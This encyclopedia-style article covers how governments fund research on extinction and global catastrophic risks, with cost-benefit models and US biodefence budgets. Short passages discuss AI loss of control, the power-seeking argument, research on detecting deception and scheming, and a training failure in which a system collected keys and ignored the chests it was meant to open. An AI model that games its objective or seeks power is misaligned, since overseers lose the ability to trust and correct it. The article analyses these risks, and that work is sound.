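# Public funding of research on human extinction and global catastrophic risk

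## What counts as public funding of research on extinction and catastrophe?

Public funding of research on human extinction and global catastrophe is the money that governments and international bodies spend on studying events that could end humanity or kill a large part of it, and on finding ways to prevent or survive them. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). A few programmes have names that state this purpose. But much of the relevant research is paid for from health, defence, space or climate science budgets that do not identify it separately, so every total depends on what someone has decided to include.

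### Existential and global catastrophic risk

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the standard definition of an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...". Bostrom classified risks by scope, from personal through local to global, and by intensity, as either endurable or terminal. Victims of an endurable risk can recover or find ways to cope, while victims of a terminal risk die or suffer damage that permanently ruins their prospects. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom counted moderate global warming, deep worldwide recessions and a world war with conventional weapons among the risks that humanity could endure, but added that endurable did not mean acceptable.

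Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers risks of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. In the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years* (2024), the philosopher Peter Singer used extreme warming to illustrate how it differs from existential risk. In his example, most of the Earth becomes too hot to live in, while Antarctica and the far north of Europe, Asia and North America become habitable. The human population shrinks, perhaps for millennia, until the planet cools and the survivors' descendants spread out again. This would be a global catastrophe of the worst kind, but if climate change can cause nothing worse, it is not an existential risk.

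In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that global warming could leave humanity unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, and called the worst cases "dangerously underexplored". The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill looked for a direct route from warming to extinction, and both judged the risk very low, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh. Roger Pielke's summary for AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that the US government's own assessment of global catastrophic risks, written by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND, does not identify climate change as existential either. The direct route therefore looks very unlikely, but the indirect one remains an open question, largely because few people have studied it.

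Congress had ordered that assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. This excludes a collapse that leaves survivors but no chance of recovery, which Bostrom counts as existential. Global catastrophic risk covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for it.

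Researchers who set numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe disagree widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues chose the loss of a quarter of the population, together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply, and admitted that the figure was partly arbitrary. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of everyone alive, which meets the first threshold but falls well short of the other two. Research aimed at preventing a similar pandemic would therefore count as work on global catastrophe only under the first threshold, and as ordinary public health under the others.

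### What the research does

Some of this research estimates how likely catastrophes are. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95 per cent of asteroids wider than a kilometre, which let Ord put the chance of one hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. There is no such record for engineered pathogens, and estimates of the risk differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought extinction from engineered pathogens extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance over the century as high as 1 in 30.

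Other researchers study how a catastrophe would unfold. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere and dims sunlight for years, and crops fail far from the fighting. For pandemics, Gopal and colleagues described a "wildfire" case, in which disease stops food, water and power supplies, and a "stealth" case, in which a pathogen infects most of humanity before symptoms appear.

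Research on prevention includes finding asteroids early, developing vaccines and designing AI systems that stay under control. Other research covers how people could survive and recover if prevention fails. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey by an American grantmaker, listed larger food stocks and protecting people and knowledge to make rebuilding possible. Seth Baum, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Open Philanthropy that most people in the field expected grain stores or bunkers to be better value than settlements in space, at least for the next several decades.

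### Three tests for what counts

The first test is whether the funder paid for the work in order to understand or reduce one of these risks. International statistics already use a similar rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the Frascati Manual, the common rulebook for counting research spending. Its chapter on budgets, *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), recommends sorting projects by the funder's primary objective. If a defence ministry pays for fuel cells to power remote bases, the project counts as defence, even though the science concerns energy.

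The manual has headings for areas such as health, defence, environment and space, but none for extinction or global catastrophe. An asteroid survey would probably be counted under space and a pandemic vaccine under health, so anyone who wants a total has to go through the budgets by hand. US biodefence is a partial exception, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Office of Management and Budget to analyse federal biodefence programmes every year using a set definition (Office of Management and Budget 2023).

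A purpose test also misses useful work. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by filling the sky with dust. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) says their paper helped prompt the first research on nuclear winter. As a study of dinosaurs, the paper would fail the test, but without the test most of geology would count.

The second test is whether the research addresses harm on a worldwide scale. The population thresholds above are one way to apply it. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, also count sudden disasters that governments and companies together could not control, and failures of critical global systems.

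The third test separates research from stockpiles and operations. The OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015) defines research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new uses for it. The outcome must be largely uncertain at the start, so buying a finished product doesn't count. When one budget pays for research as well as stockpiles or operations, the OECD tells statisticians to estimate the research share.

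A computer model of nuclear winter passes all three if it was funded to find out what a nuclear war would do. If the team uses a climate model that a government built for other reasons, only the extra work counts. There is little doubt about scale. Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. Their work counts equally, because research that lowers an estimate is still research on the risk. The label "existential" is still disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Bostrom considered the label justified because nobody could be sure that humanity would survive an all-out war.

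Grants for AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend, are harder to classify. The Alignment Project, a fund that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) created in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round. These grants are plainly for research. As for the scale of the possible harm, ÓhÉigeartaigh treats loss of control over a highly capable system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, but notes that many research leaders consider it highly unlikely.

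The fund's mixed purposes make it hard to classify. Its organisers cite future systems that nobody can fully understand or control, and the consequences for global safety. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers and officials also valued alignment for building public trust in technologies that are changing public services and creating jobs. A method that keeps a future system under control may also make today's AI office assistants more reliable. The stated concern with control is probably enough to include the whole fund, but a strict count would assess each grant separately and produce a lower total.

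Only part of the public spending on vaccines and other medical products for emergencies is for research. In the United States, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) lists this spending separately for three agencies. In fiscal year 2025, the National Institutes of Health had about $2.9 billion, chiefly for research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority had $2.1 billion for late development, manufacturing and first purchases. The Strategic National Stockpile had $1.0 billion to buy, store and replace products. The total is therefore about $2.9 billion if only the National Institutes of Health is counted, $5.0 billion if the development authority is added, and $6.0 billion if the stockpile is included too. Applying the scale test would lower all three totals, because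 the money also covers anthrax, chemical agents and radiation, which could kill many people in one country without endangering the world.

The third test excludes the stockpile itself. There is a decent argument for including it, because the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response warns that products with no commercial market may disappear if the stockpile's budget cannot cover them, and the government would then lose what it had spent on developing them. Purchases are therefore a condition of useful research, but they are not research themselves, so a count that includes them should list them separately.

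A flood defence meets none of the tests, because it is a construction project that protects one place from a local harm. Beard and colleagues give floods as the example of a risk that politicians already accept a duty to prepare for, because it is local and likely to occur soon. A study of how floods and crop failures in several regions could together cause the world's food supply to fail could count.

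### Public, philanthropic and company money

Public money comes from government budgets, and so mostly from taxes. Philanthropic money comes from foundations and private donors, and company money from firms, often AI developers in this field. A single fund can involve all three. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, with a philanthropic organisation helping to administer the grant. The fund's other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

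Under OECD rules, if a government institute has a budget of 10 million and outside clients pay for 3 million of it, only 7 million counts as public funding. Subtracting OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project's £27 million in the same way leaves roughly £21 million. That still includes money from other companies and donors, as well as public money from Canada and Australia, so the full £27 million considerably overstates British public spending. The OECD also excludes tax relief, so a tax credit for a company's own safety research is not counted, although it costs the treasury money.

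Philanthropists built the field. In 2014 Open Philanthropy found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with a combined budget of a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had about $1.1 million each. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum, supported both and helped found other centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Centre for Human Compatible AI in 2016. Beard and Torres credit that money with much of the field's growth, but suspect that some researchers kept quiet about their criticisms of the movement for fear of losing funding. Governments were presumably spending something on these risks too, but Open Philanthropy had no sense of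 how much.

### From an appeal to money spent

Between a request for research and a paid researcher lie up to seven stages, and money can go missing at each.

1. An appeal, in which people outside government ask governments to act. It binds nobody, and if it names no sum, as with the call for "significant resources" that followed a 2024 conference in Montenegro, nobody can later show that a government fell short.
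2. A political declaration, which governments adopt together without legal force. Negotiators can weaken the wording, and a duty that belongs to every signatory may end up with none of them.
3. An announced sum. It may repeat an earlier promise, spread over several years or include partners' money.
4. Legal power to spend. A legislature can cut the sum, or approve a programme and provide nothing for it.
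5. Allocation to a body such as a ministry or research council. Administration takes a share, and a broad remit lets managers favour neighbouring subjects.
6. An award to a particular team. Good applicants may be scarce, or the winning projects may have little to do with the original aim.
7. Outturn, the amount actually spent. Projects start late or stop early, and the unspent money moves to another year or goes back.

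Programmes can skip the early stages, or stall for years before the fourth while large figures circulate. The US agencies that work on medical countermeasures estimate that they need $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029. This is a professional judgement of need made without regard to competing priorities, and nobody has promised that amount. If funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026, the agencies will get about half.

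Official statistics usually count the research money a government budgets rather than what it spends. The OECD advises governments to base their final figures on what the legislature had approved by the end of the year, including any changes made during the year, and not on what agencies committed or paid out. This makes the figures quicker to produce and easier to compare between countries. Agencies can leave some of the money unspent, so a correctly reported figure can be higher than the amount paid to researchers.

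## How much could governments justify spending?

Economists usually put a money value on the deaths a programme would prevent and compare it with the programme's cost. By that method, the United States alone could justify spending tens of billions of dollars a year to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even counting only Americans alive today. Some economists have defended spending hundreds of billions a year on AI risk alone, but that figure is much less reliable. Every estimate depends on how much risk a given sum would remove, which nobody has measured.

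### Why markets and single countries pay too little

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that nobody can sell it to one person and withhold it from another. If a donor pays for a system that stops an engineered virus before it spreads, people who paid nothing are just as safe. Companies therefore cannot charge for most of this protection, and each person does best by letting others pay. Political effort has the same problem. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Shulman and Thornley note that anyone who works for a safer world bears a large part of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit, and that politicians have little incentive to act.

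A government can get round this problem at home by taxing everyone, but the problem returns between countries. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an American programme prevented a worldwide catastrophe, most of the people it saved would live elsewhere. A government that counts only its own citizens will turn down programmes that are well worth the money for the world as a whole. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, this is worth about $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries that split the cost would gain.

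The economist Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that the American and European space agencies pay for nearly all asteroid defence, while other countries get the protection for almost nothing. Chevalier expects more trouble over AI, because a country can profit by pressing ahead while others hold back. AI companies face the same temptation. The Stanford economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that each company can reason that slowing down alone would not stop the race, so it may as well stay in.

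### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than other researchers have proposed.

They rely mainly on Ord for the risk estimates. He puts the chances over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. They assume such a war would kill 5 billion people. If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one. If the risk is constant over the century, this is 1.85 per cent per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so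 5 billion deaths would be at least five people in nine. The average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. US agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of that range, about $7 million.

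Their package of measures includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. It also includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would search rivers and sewage for unfamiliar pathogens. They price all this at about $320 billion over ten years and round it up to $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans then follows in four steps:

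1. A reduction of 0.1 points, multiplied by five-ninths, takes about 0.055 points off each American's risk of death.
2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything now and the benefit came only at the end, leaves $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Counting only them lowers the benefit to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

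This calculation doesn't use the 17 per cent figure, which only makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points look modest. To support the cut itself, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 possible versions of the coming decade and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. It plausibly would, but the thought experiment isn't evidence that it would. Counting only living Americans, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.077 points, or 4 per cent of the risk they start from. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the package would fail a cost-benefit test that values a life at $7 million and just pass one that values it at $11.8 million.

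The pandemic measures have better support, because pandemics of a kind that has already happened are enough to justify them. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which is a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year. Lowering that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, more than nine-tenths of the cost of the whole package.

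The calculation makes a good case for a large prevention programme, but it doesn't show how much of the programme should be research. Running the Observatory would cost $104 billion over the decade, most of it for monitoring. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

### Future generations and refuges

A prominent argument among longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, is that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base policy on this argument. Many people reject its premise, and anyone who accepts it should be willing to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. A democratic government that tried this would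 soon lose its voters' support.

They also think the stricter policy would gain little, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and an Observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point. This reasoning is sound, but they give no numbers to support their broader judgement that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy.

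Refuges are the main exception. These are well-equipped shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. They would save very few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay. The US Justice Department has set some precedent for this by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay, for example, an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Public opinion seems open to change. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term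 consequences.

### Jones's model of spending against AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the problem as a choice between consuming more now and having a better chance of staying alive. A typical person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. For survivors the rest of life is worth V, discounted by a factor β. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible, where u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings:

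u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use. Giving up a dollar of consumption costs u′(c), the satisfaction it would have brought. Spending it on safety lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) × βV. So:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, then x = sy and c = (1 − s)y, so x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). The right side separates into three factors:

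s/(1 − s) = [−δ′(x)x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c)c)]

The first bracket is the effectiveness of spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The next term is the risk, and the last bracket is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption.

In a cautious case, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would lower a 1 per cent risk to 0.9999 per cent. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times yearly consumption per person, which is $56,000. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP could be worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations.

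The full model adds diminishing returns and a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. The baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
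| Risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Removable part of the risk 20% / 80% | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% / 80% of the removable part | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Value of life $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| Period of 5 / 20 years | 16.9% / 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The best share of GDP to spend rises with the risk and with the value placed on life. It is smaller both when money does little to reduce the risk, because spending is wasted, and when money does a lot, because a smaller sum is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Letting the risk range up to 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent. Jones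 usually summarises the result as at least 1 per cent of GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year. Ord's target is similar, at 1 per cent of world product. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a separate model and also finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the technology at all.

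Jones's annual shares are almost certainly too high, because the model's units don't match. It measures income and spending over the whole ten-year period, but the value of life in single years of consumption. It therefore counts ten years of spending towards lowering the risk, but only one year of the cost. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, far less than it costs. Yet the baseline result of 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP.

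When everything is measured in years, the best share of income to spend in the baseline is zero, and the risk has to exceed roughly 2.4 per cent before any spending is worthwhile. In the cautious case, the best share falls to 1.8 per cent of a single year's income, or 0.18 per cent a year over a decade. That is around $55 billion a year, close to the $40 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's package. Large sums can still be justified if the risk is high enough. The median AI researcher in a survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, although those questions were not about a single decade.

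In slides for a talk in August 2025, Jones called a smaller sum, $100 billion a year or a third of 1 per cent of GDP, "straightforward to justify". Ten years of this spending would cost each American about $2,900. At $10 million a life, it would have to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to break even. This is much easier to defend than spending 15.8 per cent of GDP, but somebody still has to show that the money would reduce the risk by that much.

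### How far to trust the probabilities

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be checked against a historical record. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists overconfidence and sensitivity to wording among the biases that can affect surveys of AI researchers. Lashkari also cites the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the survey questions take the point of view of people already worried about extinction. But uncertainty can raise spending as well as lower it. Lashkari notes that a government that dislikes unknown odds may plan for the worst probability it finds plausible.

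One argument for a high risk is that an AI system with almost any goal would find power useful and so would try to get it, at humanity's expense. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that this is enough to show that systems would seek it at humanity's expense. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. The argument leads to catastrophe only if systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The known training failures are much milder. In one, a system trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests.

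Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it rejected the idea. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a far more capable agent would act. Still, the argument has a gap that anyone using it to support a 10 per cent risk estimate needs to fill.

This criticism does affect calculations that count only people now alive, because if it is right, AI is less likely to kill them. It would probably do little damage to Shulman and Thornley's case, since AI accounts for about 3 per cent of their package's cost. It would do more damage to Jones's, because AI is the only risk in the model. However, Thorstad's objection does not rule out one of Jones's two routes to disaster, in which a person uses an obedient AI system to design a lethal virus.

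Thorstad's other criticisms are about the far future. One is that extinction risk reduces the value of surviving this century. If humanity faced a 17 per cent chance of extinction in every century, it would last about six centuries on average, so surviving this one would gain much less than millions of years. Economists already make a similar adjustment. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the Stern Review on climate change, which allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Another criticism is that birth rates fall as countries develop, so the future population may be far smaller than longtermists suppose.

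A second reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that even if the chance of a vast future population were only 1 per cent, the expected benefit would fall only a hundredfold and remain enormous. That may be right, but a government that accepted this argument would be letting a small chance of a huge benefit outweigh everything else, which Shulman and Thornley set out to avoid. The two criticisms weaken the case for refuges, because almost all the benefit of a refuge lies in the future. They do not affect Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion figure or Jones's main results, which place no value on people not yet born.

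### One value of life for everyone's death

Agencies work out the value of a statistical life from small risks to a few people at a time. Shulman and Thornley stay fairly close to that range. Their package would cut each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000 and cost about $1,200 per person over ten years. Jones's introductory example extrapolates further, to spending $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1 per cent risk. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a tiny risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger.

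Chevalier questions whether societies treat the death of everyone as the sum of individual deaths, as both calculations assume. Chevalier puts US spending on asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion and estimates that it lowered the chance of an impact wiping out the country's population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected deaths averted at some $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. The estimate is rough, since it includes a guess that the programme halved the risk.

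Chevalier's suggestion that the public has trouble judging very small probabilities seems more likely than the other explanation, that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it would involve. In a Pew survey, 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, which suggests they are not indifferent to the risk. Low spending in the past is better evidence of how much politicians are willing to spend than of how much protection is worth.

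Adding up amounts calculated separately for each risk can also be misleading. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if each programme is worth its cost on its own, because paying for one leaves people with less to spend on the next. This hardly matters at $40 billion a year, which is little more than 0.1 per cent of American GDP. It would matter a great deal if a government tried to spend 15 per cent of GDP on AI and then calculated how much to spend on pandemics as though that money were still available.

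### Would the money reduce the risk?

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) says the most important number is how much risk reduction a dollar buys. They add that people trying to make AI safer often accuse one another of making it more dangerous.

The best evidence on what a modest sum would achieve comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), in which 53 of the 515 invited researchers rated technical areas of AI reliability and security. Each rated only the areas they knew from a list of 105. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

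Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked highest, with 5.0 for importance and 4.25 for progress. Tests for whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came next, followed by tests for deception and scheming. Only three or four people rated each of these areas, so their exact order means little. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents (4.67 and 4.22), and sixteen rated the detection of hidden capabilities (4.38 and 4.25). All but one of the 53 people rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions.

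These answers support spending $10 million on each of quite a few research areas, but not spending $100 billion a year. Giving $10 million to all 105 areas would cost $1.05 billion over two years, and the lowest-ranked areas, mostly machine-learning theory, would be poor choices. The survey measured expected progress in research, which may not lower the risk of extinction much. A hundred deaths is also far short of a global catastrophe. The respondents may have favoured their own fields, and O'Brien and colleagues collected their answers between December 2024 and March 2025, before a good deal of change in the models.

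Some important work needs more than $10 million. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for progress, and securing the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.0. For such problems, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years. A government budget could fund these programmes where small grants can't, though the survey gives no estimate of how much more money would be enough.

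Governments need not pay for all AI safety research. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund it, and a regulator could require companies to do more of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. In the model, if customers gave up about a tenth of the services they would otherwise receive during a period of rapid AI progress, and the company used the freed computing power for safety research early on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger were lower. Gan chose the starting probabilities as scenarios, and the size of the fall depends on assumptions about how well safety research works. Requiring companies to shift computing power in this way would cost the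 treasury little beyond enforcement, so even a sound estimate of what society should spend on AI safety would not determine how much should come from the public budget.

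## How much do governments spend now, risk by risk?

Official statistics give no world total for research on extinction and global catastrophe. Funding for a selection of American, German and United Nations programmes on pandemics, nuclear war and the end of civilisation comes to about $12 million a year on a strict count and about $9.5 billion on a loose one. Nearly all the money in the loose count is American, and most of it goes to infectious disease.

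### The 0.001 per cent estimate

The figure that campaigners repeat most often is Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020) he wrote that "we" spend less than a thousandth of a per cent of gross world product on reducing existential risk. World product was then about $85 trillion, so the limit in dollars is:

0.001% × $85 trillion = 0.00001 × $85 trillion = $850 million a year

*Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, by Ord, Mercer and colleagues, gives a much smaller figure for Ord's estimate of global spending, "in the order of $100 million". That is about 0.00012 per cent of world product, or roughly an eighth of $850 million. The two figures are compatible, because the $850 million is an upper limit and the $100 million is a rough estimate of actual spending.

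The gap between $100 million and the upper limit of $850 million matters when people use the figures to set targets. Ord has suggested that the world should eventually spend 1 per cent of its product on these risks, which Singer, writing in the Oman Observer, calls a thousand times the 2020 level. It is a thousand times the upper limit, but 8,500 times $100 million. Ord also proposed at least a hundredfold rise, so that humanity would spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, a market worth about $60 billion in 2018. A hundredfold rise from $850 million gives $85 billion, more than the ice cream market, but from $100 million it gives only $10 billion.

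Singer also changes who is doing the spending. He first follows Ord in reporting the estimate as a share of world product that humanity spends, but a few paragraphs later he describes it as what governments were spending. Philanthropists paid for much of the early work on existential risk, so governments must have spent less than the full $100 million. However, the US government alone spends several times $850 million a year on research into dangerous pathogens, so Ord's limit can hold only if it excludes most of that research. The estimate is reasonable for what people spent specifically on existential risk, but it is a poor guide to government budgets. The statement that followed the Montenegro conference nevertheless cites it in an appeal to governments.

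### Pandemics and biological weapons

Congress gave four US health agencies $6.7 billion for medical countermeasures in fiscal year 2025, according to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Of this, $6.0 billion went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) and the national stockpile. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received about $440 million for work such as laboratory testing and advice to doctors, and the Food and Drug Administration received $261 million, mainly to review new products.

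This total leaves out the military's own countermeasure programmes, disease surveillance for veterans, and all emergency money. But it also includes a 2025 figure from NIH that the agency warns is an overestimate. NIH based that figure on its 2024 spending in the category of biodefence and related countermeasures. Its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds most of this research, has since merged its biodefence programme area into a general programme on infectious disease.

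The NIH figure for 2026 is harder to believe. ASPR shows NIH's countermeasure research rising to $3.5 billion under the president's budget for that year, but the same budget would have cut NIAID by 36 per cent, to $4.2 billion, according to NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2026*. If most of the $3.5 billion came from NIAID, countermeasures would take up most of the budget of an institute that also studies HIV, asthma and food allergies. Congress did not adopt the cut. The American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page* puts NIAID's 2026 budget at $6.5 billion and the president's proposal for 2027 at $4.75 billion.

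BARDA also received more than the president had requested, with $2.2 billion instead of $1.8 billion. ASPR's operating plan for 2026 lists $1,050 million for BARDA's main development work, $850 million for Project BioShield, which helps bring new products into use and makes the first purchases, and $308 million for pandemic influenza (ASPR 2026).

Of that sum, only $10 million, less than half a per cent, is for "Disease X", a name for a serious disease that nobody has yet identified. This entry comes closest to covering a new engineered pathogen. It understates the relevant work, because BARDA also develops antivirals that act on many viruses and vaccine designs that manufacturers can adapt quickly. But much of the remaining money is for familiar threats. BARDA can use BioShield funds only against dangers that the Department of Homeland Security has formally declared a material threat, and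 the biological ones include anthrax, botulism, smallpox, plague and Ebola. The agencies estimate that they need almost $1.8 billion between 2025 and 2029 for anthrax and botulism alone, neither of which could start a pandemic.

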